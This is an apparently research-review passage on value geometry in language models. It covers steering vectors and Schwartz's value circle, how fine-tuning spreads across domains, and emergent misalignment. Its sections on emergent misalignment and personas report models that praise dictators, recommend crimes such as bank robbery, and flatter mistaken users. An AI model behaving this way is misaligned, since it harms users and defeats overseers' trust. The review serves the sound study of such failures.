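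Factors other than size also affect the score, since Gemma 4 31B scored 0.38 while Qwen3.5-4B, about an eighth as large, scored 0.41. Comparisons between model families also need care, because Abootorabi and colleagues report 0.37 for CAA on Llama 3.1 8B in this part of the study but 0.50 in their comparison of methods. That difference is slightly larger than the one between Falcon-7B, at 0.20, and Mistral-7B, at 0.32.

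Training to follow instructions weakened the circle. In Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation fell for all seven methods, and by about half for CAA. The researchers call this "value geometry drift" and suggest that later training preserves less of the value structure a model acquires in pretraining.

The evidence comes from one pair of models and may not hold in general. Yu and colleagues found that the same kind of training made moral foundations less distinct in one model but made care more distinct in another.

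### Whether steering one value moves the others

A circular arrangement of vectors has practical consequences only if steering towards one value changes the model's choices about others. Abootorabi and colleagues tested this in three steps:

1. They steered a model towards one value and measured how often it chose the answers that expressed each of the other 19. Repeating this for every value gave 380 changes relative to the unsteered model.
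2. They arranged the changes in a table, with a row for the value they steered towards and a column for the value they measured, and subtracted the row and column averages. This removes the advantage of vectors that raise everything and of values that are easy to raise.
3. They multiplied each remaining change by the theoretical similarity of the two values, cos(k × 18°), and averaged the results. The score is high if neighbours gain more than average and opposites gain less.

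The centring in step 2 makes the circle easier to detect, but it also changes what a negative number means. Suppose that steering towards benevolence raises universalism by 8 points, security by 5 and achievement by 2, and that all three are equally easy to raise on average. After the researchers subtract the row average of 5, the changes are +3, 0 and −3. Achievement now appears to have fallen, although the model chose it more often after steering. Abootorabi and colleagues write that steering suppresses opposing values, but their centred scores show only that opposing values do worse than average. That would also happen if the shared part of the values were large, as in the earlier example where c was 0.6.

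With that qualification, vectors that formed better circles also had more orderly effects. Across 14 combinations of method and model, the transfer score had a rank correlation of 0.84 with how closely the vectors matched the circle. Its correlation with the gain on the target value was almost as high, at 0.78, and 14 cases are too few to show that the difference is real. In Llama, it is hard to tell whether better circles or stronger steering explains the transfer scores, because the three methods with the best circles also steered much more strongly than the rest.

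Qwen allows a better comparison because most of the methods had similar gains on it. The researchers averaged the centred changes at each of the ten possible distances around the circle and tested whether the averages fell as distance increased. A score of 1 would mean a steady fall. The methods based on activation differences scored between 0.33 and 0.83, and the others between 0.08 and 0.20. OPT and ODESteer, for example, had nearly equal gains on the target value but scored 0.08 and 0.33.

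A score based on ten averages has to reach about 0.65 to be significant by the usual test, so ODESteer's result could be chance. The higher scores are more convincing, especially because the pattern recurred in Llama, where the methods based on activation differences scored between 0.43 and 0.99 and the others scored below zero. However, the researchers held out 20 of each value's 200 items for testing, so one different answer shifts the measured change for that value by 5 percentage points.

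### Prompted values, combined values and cultural axes

Researchers can also find the circle without labelled arguments. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) used 26,334 requests people had made to chatbots to collect two sets of answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one with no special instruction and one with an instruction to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten original values. In each set, they took the difference of means between answers that expressed the value and answers that did not.

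Each value then had an unprompted and a prompted vector. Han and colleagues split each pair into a common direction and a perpendicular direction that captured the difference between the two vectors. The first two principal components explained 72.5 per cent of the variation among the ten common directions, compared with about 22 per cent for ten unrelated directions. Values from the same group clustered together on the resulting map. After Procrustes analysis, Schwartz's circle accounted for roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in the positions of the four groups. The ten individual values matched the circle less closely, but still better than random baselines. The perpendicular directions did not form the circle.

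This adds to the steering study because the model had already been instruction-tuned, so that training need not erase the circle. The ten values are also distinct, whereas the list of 20 includes pairs, such as two kinds of benevolence, that would be close together in any sensible arrangement.

Han and colleagues also steered the model on a benchmark of power-seeking and ethical violations. The vector for power increased both, and the vector for benevolence reduced both. This fits the theory because the two values lie on opposite sides of the circle, but a good–bad axis would predict the same result if the model represented power as bad.

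Controlling several values at once is harder than controlling one. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to express chosen values at chosen strengths. They report that the models responded asymmetrically to the requested strength, and identify a "strong-anchor dominance effect". If the circle were a complete description, equal and opposite requests would have equal and opposite effects, and the effects of two requests would add up.

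Steering a model along one axis of cultural values can also shift it along another. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) uses two axes that sociologists derive from the World Values Survey, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash draft everyday dilemmas for each axis, such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones, and chose the final set by hand. They then steered three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The shift along the untargeted axis was 72 to 81 per cent as large as the shift along the targeted one. Adding a description of a country to the prompt reduced this to 53 per cent in Llama but had little effect in the other two models.

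Dang and colleagues note that the two axes are also related in people, with a correlation of 0.47 across countries, and suggest that the models reflect this. The direction is the same, but a correlation between countries and a ratio of shifts in one model measure different things, so comparing them cannot show that the models link the axes as strongly as people do. The models might also treat secular and self-expressive answers alike because both sound modern or liberal. Dang and colleagues had only two axes, so they could not test for a wider pattern the way Abootorabi and colleagues could with 20 values.

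### Which values occur together in text

A model might form the circle just because related values appear in the same texts. *Value Faces* (2026) reports that the values people display in conversation follow Schwartz's order. The average correlation between ratings was 0.26 for neighbouring values and fell steadily with distance to −0.17 for opposite values. A model trained to predict such text could learn this pattern without representing any conflict between goals.

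Psychologists have raised a similar doubt about people, who might rate "obedient" and "polite" alike because the words have related meanings. Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2007), in *Basic human values*, timed people as they rated the importance of values in pairs. People rated the second value faster when it was closely related or opposed to the first than when it was unrelated. Similarity of meaning did not explain the effect. Nobody has run an equivalent test on the models' vectors, but Abootorabi and colleagues repeated their analysis on three other sets of items. The table gives the rank correlations with the circle.

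| Items | CAA, Qwen | SAS, Qwen | CAA, Llama | SAS, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 200 different items per value | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Paraphrases of the questions and answers | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| More items with only one value label | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

The behaviour-based methods stayed near zero throughout. The tests with different items and with paraphrases show that the circle does not depend on one lucky sample or on particular words. But paraphrasing keeps the topic, so an argument for feeding the hungry still concerns both benevolence and universalism when reworded. The paraphrase control therefore cannot rule out that neighbouring values share topics.

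The collection's 9,324 arguments produced about 25,500 items, so a typical argument appears under two or three values. Vectors for values that people often assign to the same argument could therefore be similar because they come from similar texts. When the researchers favoured arguments with a single label, the correlations fell by about a third in Qwen and by less in Llama. Only about half the items in that set had one label, so overlap could still explain part of the remaining correlation. The correlation for unsteered activations also fell, which suggests that the change in the mix of items caused part of the drop.

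A stricter test would hold the topic fixed. For example, a researcher could collect arguments for school uniforms that appeal to safety, tradition, equality and pupils' freedom from fashion, and do the same for many other topics. If the vectors still formed a circle, shared topics could not be the reason.

Whether a model uses the circle matters more for predicting its behaviour than where the circle came from. Structure learned from word patterns can still influence a model's choices, and the transfer test suggests that the circle does. But if the circle reflects topics, its influence may disappear when a familiar value arises in an unfamiliar setting.

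### Why equally effective vectors can differ

How clearly the circle appears also depends on how researchers obtain the vectors. In Qwen, OPT and SphericalSteer raised the target value by almost the same amount, but their vectors' correlations with the circle were 0.11 and 0.40, respectively. A researcher who used only OPT would have concluded that the model has no circle.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain how very different vectors can have the same effect. For a small push v, the change in the model's output is approximately Jv, where J is a table of numbers describing how the later layers respond. Some directions v₀ have no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0. Adding one of them to a steering vector gives

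J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Observing the output can therefore never reveal which of the two vectors matches the model's own representation.

Venkatesh and Kurapath compared two ways of building steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in two models. The cosines between the two vectors for the same trait ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects on the trait differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. This is weaker evidence than the mathematical argument, because two vectors that both had little effect would also look equivalent. Venkatesh and Kurapath also scored only the trait they were steering, so the vectors could have had different effects on other traits.

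The values study suggests that such differences are common. OPT and SphericalSteer had similar gains on the target value but different effects on the other values, so their vectors must differ in directions that the later layers use. Optimising a vector for one behaviour doesn't constrain its side effects, so the vector can move other values in any pattern. A difference of means depends on where the model already places texts that express the value, so it preserves more of the relations between values.

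The gap between the two kinds of method persisted in both models with paraphrases and fresh samples, which supports this account. The circle is a repeatable property of how these models represent texts that express values, but the side effects of changing those values do not always follow it. Value training also adjusts a model according to its behaviour, although it changes the parameters instead of adding a vector, so its side effects may not follow the circle either.

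## How training on one domain spreads to others

Training on one domain can change a model's behavior in another only by changing parameters that both domains use. In a very simple model, a short calculation is enough to determine how far the effect spreads.

### One training step

Suppose a model's activations are fixed and its only trainable part is a readout, a list of weights w that turns the activation φ(x) for a text x into a score:

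f(x) = w · φ(x)

The score could be how strongly the model favours a particular answer. To bring it closer to a target y, training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error ½(y − f(x))² fastest. With a learning rate η, which sets the size of the step, the weights change by

Δw = η (y − f(x)) φ(x)

The same weights score every other text, so the score of a text x′ that was not in the training data changes by

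Δf(x′) = Δw · φ(x′) = η (y − f(x)) [φ(x) · φ(x′)]

The learning rate and the error are the same for every x′, so how much training on x spreads to x′ depends only on φ(x) · φ(x′), the inner product of the two activations. This equals the cosine of the angle between them multiplied by both lengths.

Suppose an activation has three numbers that represent how reckless an answer is, whether it concerns medicine, and whether it concerns DIY. A trainer raises the score of a reckless medical answer, using a learning rate of 0.1 and an error of 1.

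| Answer | Activation | Inner product with the training example | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless medical | (2, 1, 0) | 5 | +0.5 |
| Careful medical | (−2, 1, 0) | −3 | −0.3 |
| Reckless DIY | (2, 0, 1) | 4 | +0.4 |
| Careful DIY | (−2, 0, 1) | −4 | −0.4 |

The reckless DIY answer gains almost as much from training as the reckless medical one, even though the training data contained nothing about DIY. The effect carries over because the two domains share a direction for recklessness.

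Now suppose the domains have the same arrangement but lie in separate directions. Each activation has four numbers: recklessness in medicine, recklessness in DIY, and one number for each topic. The medical answers are at (2, 0, 1, 0) and (−2, 0, 1, 0), and the DIY answers are at (0, 2, 0, 1) and (0, −2, 0, 1). The reckless and careful answers are 4 apart in each domain. But the inner product of any medical answer with any DIY answer is 0, so training on medicine does not change the DIY scores.

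A later layer can restore the link between the domains by mapping one onto the other. If the next layer adds the first two numbers together, the reckless answers become (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), as in the table, and training a readout on that layer's output in one domain will also affect the other. The mapping has to come before the weights that training changes. If those weights act on the activations while the domains are still at right angles, training in one domain won't affect the other, whatever later layers do.

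Fine-tuning usually changes weights in many layers, and each layer contributes to the spread. The representations of two domains could be at right angles at layer 10 and aligned at layer 20, so a right angle at one layer does not rule out spread.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation is first-order, so it covers only one step, small enough that nothing else changes. In a real model, training also changes the activations. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) derives a similar formula for that case, with a kernel in place of the inner product. The kernel measures how similarly the features of two texts respond to small changes in the parameters. The formula holds only while the parameters stay close to their starting values.

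*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) gives some reason to think that fine-tuning meets this condition. In its example of a three-layer linear network, the higher-order term that a first-order calculation ignores is large in pretraining and small in fine-tuning. The calculation still does not account for the effect of hundreds of successive steps or for optimisers that rescale the step for each weight.

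It also omits the large component that nearly all activations share. This component makes most inner products positive, so almost any training affects almost everything a little. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compared the first training step on various texts with the parameter change that would most quickly raise Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's preference for misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The step for insecure code had a cosine of 0.019 with that change, thousands of times the figure for a random direction. But the step for ordinary harmless chat had a cosine of 0.023, so a positive overlap is evidently not enough to produce misalignment.

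The inner product is symmetric, like the cosine, but the actual spread between two domains need not be. In the same model, training on bad financial advice raised the preference for misaligned answers to medical questions more than four times as much as training on bad medical advice did for financial questions. The geometry alone could not explain this difference, but the size of the errors or the content of the two datasets could.

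### Changing the geometry directly

Models with better geometry may generalize better for some unrelated reason, so the best evidence comes from changing the geometry and retraining. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, did this in a small artificial world where they knew the right geometry. The world contained 5,175 cities, identified in the training text only by codes such as "p_6400". They trained small language models on statements about the cities, such as the distance between two of them, from which the models had to infer the map.

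Yang and Park then fine-tuned the models on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that each join two cities. In every training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test mixed the two groups, so a model could pass only if what it learned within each group carried over to combinations of both.

They pretrained 278 models that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. The models' losses on the pretraining text were within 5 per cent of one another, but after fine-tuning, their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Most of the models that failed this test had learned the training task well.

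To test whether the internal map was the cause, Yang and Park added each city's true coordinates to the model's activations throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed test rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but wrong position, accuracy stayed at 0.17. The shuffled coordinates identified each city just as clearly, so the gain must have come from the correct geometry.

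They also trained weak models to imitate a strong one. Imitating its activations raised two weak models to 0.28 and 0.27, while imitating its outputs left them near the bottom. Models that behave similarly can therefore generalize differently after further training, and their behaviour beforehand does little to predict the difference.

In an experiment that resembles the case of two domains in separate directions, Yang and Park pretrained models on text that never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. The models formed two separate maps. Fine-tuning on the missing relations blurred the maps together without properly joining them, and accuracy on the mixed test remained poor in all 25 runs. Having the models imitate the activations of a model with a single map did help. If this holds for larger models, two domains that pretraining has kept apart will be hard to link afterwards.

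The coordinates determine the answer to every question about angles, so this task depends on geometry far more directly than honesty or kindness does. Yang and Park repeated only the imitation experiment in ordinary language models, with 160 and 410 million parameters. In the smaller one, copying activations from a deep layer of a better model raised accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40 on questions that combine two facts. Accuracy was 0.26 when the model only had to stay close to its own earlier activations. They also found no simple measure of a pretrained model's geometry that reliably identified the good seeds.

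In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026), the training itself targeted the geometry of the models' representations. Llama and Qwen models were rewarded for correctly answering "left" or "right" to each of four nonsense words. Occasionally, all the correct answers reversed without warning. A model that represents the hidden rule separately from the words can switch its answers for the other three words after one mistake.

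Zeng and Wang fine-tuned the models to make the direction from one hidden rule to the other the same across different responses and rewards. They did the same for the directions that represent the response and the reward. Although they did not train the models to predict answers, the share of sessions in which a model switched after a single mistake rose from 16.2 to 43.2 per cent. The effect on accuracy was largest when they trained the higher layers and was not significant when they trained only the lower ones.

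This is close to a direct test of a shared direction, because what the models learned about one word now applied to others. However, Zeng and Wang needed labels for the hidden rule to compute the directions, so the training also gave the models information about how the task worked. Ordinary training on examples of the task had a larger effect, at 76.1 per cent, and also brought the directions for the hidden rule closer to parallel.

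### Emergent misalignment

Neither of these experiments trained a value. The best-known case of a value spreading is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

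Wang and colleagues produced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o by training it on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on another model. A reward carries far less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the training draws on something the model already represents.

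Good behaviour can spread too. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on correct health advice. After 35 small training steps, only 0.5 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

One explanation is that fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared three versions of a Qwen coding model: pretrained, instruction-trained, and further trained on insecure code. The pretrained and insecure-code versions gave similarly high probabilities to a harmful answer, while the instruction-trained version gave it a much lower probability. The paper also reports a direction in activation space that responds both to insecure code and to harmful answers in general, and suggests that this is why damage in one domain affects others.

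Two findings suggest that erosion of earlier training isn't the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues found about as much emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests as in one that had, although the former had received other training that could erode. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that the questions a fine-tuned model answered harmfully were only loosely related to those the pretrained model answered harmfully, with correlations averaging about 0.3.

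### Whether different bad datasets have the same effect

Different kinds of bad training may each spread widely because they all push a model along the same direction. In 2025, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues reported that models trained on different datasets had similar misalignment directions. They computed each direction as the difference between a model's mean activations on bad and good answers. According to Li and colleagues, the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8.

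A shared direction could still arise from different internal calculations. Haseeb and Tahir (2026, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*) therefore looked for common components in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads by how much each moved the original model's activations towards the misaligned direction. The same three heads were in the top five for all three copies.

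Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the outputs of the same heads in the original model. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads | Random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

They also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between the copies. Another copy's heads restored on average between 59 and 119 per cent of the original heads' effect on the preference for misaligned answers, depending on the pair, so the heads are partly interchangeable. These tests used only nine prompts, and Haseeb and Tahir derived all three directions from the same set of answers, written by the medical copy. Using the same answers could make the three copies look more alike than they are.

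The training data in these studies may also be too similar to support a general conclusion. In the medical, financial and sports data, a person asks for help and receives a harmful reply. In an OLMo model, Li and colleagues found a cosine of 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. They also rewrote the bad medical advice as code, keeping its content, and in a Qwen model the cosine between the directions from the two versions was only 0.46. Across their experiments, changing the format like this reduced misalignment by about half.

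Li and colleagues also removed the insecure-code direction from the OLMo model trained on medical advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent, even though that direction was almost at right angles to the model's own and removing it should have made little difference. Removing the model's own direction lowered the share from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent. So there is good evidence that datasets of one type share a direction, but not that all bad training uses the same one.

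### The persona account

The explanation considered so far is that training on bad medical advice also leads a model to give bad DIY advice because the model represents recklessness in both domains with overlapping directions. A rival explanation is that training changes which character the model portrays, and the new character behaves badly in every domain.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on an Anthropic blog, proposes that a model learns many personas in pretraining because predicting text by many kinds of people requires learning what each kind is likely to write. These personas include real people, fictional characters and robots from stories. On this view, later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies users read. For any training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer to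 that prompt, and predict that training will make the Assistant more like that character.

The process resembles Bayes's rule for updating on evidence. Suppose that 1 in 100 possible characters is malicious, that a malicious one slips a security flaw into its code half the time, and that a well-meaning one does so 1 per cent of the time. After one flawed program, the probability that the character is malicious is

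(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34

After a second such answer, the probability is about 0.96. But if the prompt asks for flawed code to use in a class, both kinds of character would supply it, so the probability stays at 0.01. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain inoculation prompting, in which developers add an explicit request for insecure code to the training prompts and can then train on the same answers without causing broad misalignment.

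Wang and colleagues give a similar account, in which training strengthens a misaligned persona because this is an effective way to make the bad answers in the training data more probable. The persona also includes many other behaviours, which then appear outside the training domain. The phrase "bad boy persona" even appeared in the reasoning of some models they had rewarded for wrong answers.

Researchers look for personas inside models by extracting persona vectors. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) prompted models to continue text about a character who either had or lacked a trait such as evil, sycophancy or humour. It kept the coherent continuations that clearly fitted the prompt and took the difference between the two groups' mean activations. In OLMo-3-7B, this produced working vectors after only 0.22 per cent of pretraining.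 These early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, but they could still steer the finished chat model, so later training did not create these directions.

### Evidence that separates the two accounts

On both accounts, training moves a model along directions that several domains share. The accounts differ over whether those directions represent a quality that many actions share or the character who is speaking. Because a persona vector is also a direction, evidence that misaligned models share a direction does not favour either account.

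Training sometimes spreads between traits that have no value in common, which favours the persona account. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states. The two behaviours aren't linked by a good–bad axis, but a nineteenth-century writer would plausibly show both. Another model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German, although its training had included no examples of German replies.

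Training a model to express unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also causes some misalignment. Li and colleagues found a cosine of 0.80 between the resulting direction and the one from bad medical advice. A shared good–bad axis would predict both results, whereas the persona account explains them only if people with odd tastes in music tend to be malicious, or at least if models associate the two.

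Training on the same flawed code leads to different behaviour depending on why the user wants it. This seems to favour the persona account, but a model that represented only how good or bad an action is could also distinguish the cases, because the user's purpose changes the value of the act. Giving students a flawed program to study is helpful, while secretly giving it to a customer is harmful.

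The size of the framing effect is also uncertain. Giordani found that the parameter changes from the two framings were often at right angles or opposed, but only after subtracting an average from each. If that average covered both framings, the subtraction would tend to make them look opposed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compared the first training steps without subtracting an average. Insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers only about 7 per cent harder than the same code with an educational purpose. After training, the models given the educational purpose produced slightly more misaligned answers, at 4.5 to 8.0 per cent, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for those trained without it.

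The same paper contains a more direct test. To find the persona subspace, a model was run on identical answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Since the answers did not change, the difference in activations had to come from the description. Subspaces from four unrelated domains had an overlap of 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random ones. Adding the subspace to the untouched model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning prevented emergent misalignment.

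This is the best evidence for the persona account, but it has two weaknesses. First, "reckless" and "cautious" describe actions as well as people, so the subspace could represent recklessness in general. Second, blocking the subspace during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in the training data, so it may have had nothing to generalize. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misaligned answers.

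If training simply gave a model an evil character, its effects should not depend much on how closely a question resembles the training data. Li and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models instructed to be evil. Malice in the fine-tuned models again declined with distance from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75, compared with −0.08 in the instructed models. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general change of persona. However, the instructed models differed widely. The correlation was −0.66 in OLMo, almost the same as with fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Gemma. The persona account could also still hold if training selects a character only partially, and most strongly in familiar settings.

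The misbehaviour also varies more than a single character would explain. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Pushing GPT-4o along the "toxic persona" direction led it to recommend more crimes but did not make it less accurate, so that character alone cannot explain the fine-tuned models' factual errors. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe the result of such training as a broadly coherent "evil" persona, but *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new persona will be.

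Harmful training may damage a model's ability to represent characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that misaligned models answering questionnaires in character chose extreme ratings more often and gave less consistent answers when asked again. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for different personas also varied along fewer dimensions than before. Selecting one character from a repertoire should leave the others intact, so harmful training must do more than select a character.

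Misaligned models' ratings of themselves provide further evidence. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* cites earlier work in which these ratings tracked how misaligned the models had become. If training had reversed what a model represents as good, as Cho and colleagues suspect it might, a misaligned model should have rated itself favorably. Accurate ratings suggest that the model still has usable concepts of good and bad and is portraying someone who acts badly.

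*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) derives further predictions from the persona account. Emergent misalignment should be stronger when the training data convey a disposition than when they only contain errors, and a trigger should be able to switch a learned character on and off. Neither prediction is decisive, because a value direction could also explain both results. A harmful disposition is worse than an honest mistake, and a trigger could switch on a value direction as well as a character.

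An experiment could distinguish between these accounts. Researchers would choose a harmless habit, such as an unusual spelling, and write two sets of stories in which it appears equally often alongside cruelty. The cruel characters would use the spelling in one set, and their victims would use it in the other. The researchers would train a separate copy of a model on each set, then fine-tune both copies to use the spelling in ordinary replies. Only the first copy should become crueller if behaviour spreads through the kind of character the model associates with the spelling, but both copies should become crueller if it spreads because concepts that occur together come to overlap.

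## When the spread of trained values can be predicted and when it breaks

A developer can sometimes predict how far the effects of training will spread without knowing why they spread. If training on bad medical advice has led four models to give bad DIY advice, it will probably do the same in a fifth, whether the cause is an overlap between concepts or a change in the model's character. Other predictions are much harder, and a behaviour that spreads predictably may still be difficult to contain.

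### What prediction and fragility mean

The easiest kind of prediction is extrapolation. A developer who has measured behaviour in two domains after many training runs can measure one domain in a new model and infer the other from the trend. Forecasting from activations is harder, because the developer measures a model's activations before training and has to estimate how it will behave afterwards. The geometric argument is meant to support predictions of this kind. The hardest kind is foresight, which means anticipating what a model will do in a type of situation that nobody has tested. For example, a developer who has trained a model only in conversations may need to know how it will act once it controls a company's email.

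Trained values can be fragile because a little bad data has wide effects, because good training has only narrow effects, or because later training undoes the good training. Each of these can occur without the others. For instance, good training might have narrow effects but be very hard to undo.

### Extrapolating from earlier training runs

Mukherjee and colleagues tested extrapolation on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models either to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic, agreeing with users who are wrong. In one sycophantic example, the assistant warmly agrees with a user who believes the right response to a competitor's legal threat is to send over all of the company's confidential information. They varied the learning rate, the number of examples and other settings, so some models barely picked up the behaviour and others showed it in almost every answer.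 They then recorded the share of bad answers in the training domain and several other domains.

Percentages cannot go below 0 or above 100, so a plot of one domain's percentages against another's tends to bend near the ends. The probit transform removes much of this bend. It replaces a percentage with a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, that has that percentage of the curve to its left. Thus 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 98 per cent becomes 2. After this transform, the results fell close to a straight line:

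Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_training)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, p is the share of bad answers in each domain, α is the line's intercept and β is its slope. The slope from medical to DIY advice was between 0.56 and 0.70, depending on how the researchers scored the answers. The table uses a slope of 0.6 and an invented α of −0.5.

| Bad answers in the training domain | Probit | Predicted probit in the other domain | Predicted bad answers there |
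|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | −1.1 | 14% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.5 | 31% |
| 84% | 1 | 0.1 | 54% |
| 98% | 2 | 0.7 | 76% |

In each of the 14 pairs of domains in the main analysis, a single line fitted to all five models explained at least 90 per cent of the variation (R² ≥ 0.9). The linear relationship also held under the stricter scoring rule that counts only plainly misaligned answers, although the rates were much lower.

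To test whether the line could predict results it hadn't been fitted to, the researchers left out one model at a time, fitted the line to the other four, and used it to predict the missing model's results. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the line did no better than guessing that model's average every time. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice, and 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice scored below zero.

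The R² scores of 0.94 and 0.67 exaggerate the difference in accuracy, because the typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviours. R² compares the errors with how much the rates vary, so it can be very low when the rates vary little. In one example from Mukherjee and colleagues, R² was −6.81 although the error was only 14 points. Predictions with a 10-point error can distinguish a lesson that spreads widely from one that barely spreads, but they can't certify that a model is safe, because a predicted rate of 5 per cent could easily turn out to be 15.

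Some models do depart from the common line. After training on dangerous sports advice, the slope towards medical advice was 0.16 in OLMo and between 0.39 and 0.66 in the other four models. A developer who relied on results from the other four would have expected OLMo's medical advice to worsen much faster than it did.

None of these predictions required measuring an activation. The lines are equally consistent with overlapping directions and with a change of persona, so they don't favor either account. Such lines may not be specific to values. When the researchers trained a Qwen model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, its scores on other kinds of text and in other languages also followed approximate lines.

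Extrapolation also works only for pairs of domains that someone has already tested. The training sets contained at least 2,048 examples, all showing the bad behaviour, so the lines do not predict how far that behaviour would spread if a few bad examples were mixed into a large set of good ones, which is the case that should worry a careful developer most.

### Changing how far a lesson spreads

Most training settings move a model along the line without changing the line's slope. Mukherjee and colleagues restrained the fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in two common ways, by training only a small set of added parameters and by pulling the parameters towards zero during training. Neither changed the slope by more than 0.13. With these methods, the model gave safer DIY advice mainly because it learned less of the bad medical advice.

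*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a similar result for schedules that raise and lower the learning rate during training. It compares runs of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, looking for pairs in which the run that learned the advice better also behaved better elsewhere. The largest advantage in behavior was 16 points out of 100 on 24 questions about harmful subjects, but only 2 points on the full set of 320 questions, so the apparent exceptions were mostly noise.

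Choosing which layers to train had a larger effect. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three neighbouring layers at a time and left the rest unchanged. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of domains. In OLMo, for example, the slope from medical advice to extreme sports was 1.15 when they trained the first three layers, 0.82 when they trained the whole model and 0.69 when they trained the last three.

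A lower slope does not guarantee fewer unsafe answers, because the line's height may also differ. The researchers therefore matched runs that gave nearly the same share of unsafe answers in the training domain. Over all 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers reduced unsafe answers in other domains by a median of 2 points. In the 376 comparisons where at least half the answers in the training domain were unsafe, the median reduction was 28 points. Most of the runs came from one Qwen model, so the size of the reduction is less certain for other models.

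In the simple readout calculation, how far training spreads from one domain to another depends on how much the two overlap at the weights that training changes. Greater overlap between medical and DIY texts in early layers than in late ones could explain the effect of depth, but the researchers did not compare the overlaps. Steering had its strongest effect at middle layers, but its slope showed no consistent trend from early to late layers. So a developer cannot assume that training will spread furthest at the layers where a steering vector is strongest.

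For sycophancy, the choice of layers hardly mattered. The results lay near the line of equal rates, meaning a model trained to agree with mistaken users about law agreed with them about as often on finance, security and sport. This may be because sycophancy is a way of treating the user that doesn't depend on the subject, whereas dangerous advice requires different content in each domain.

### Forecasting from activations

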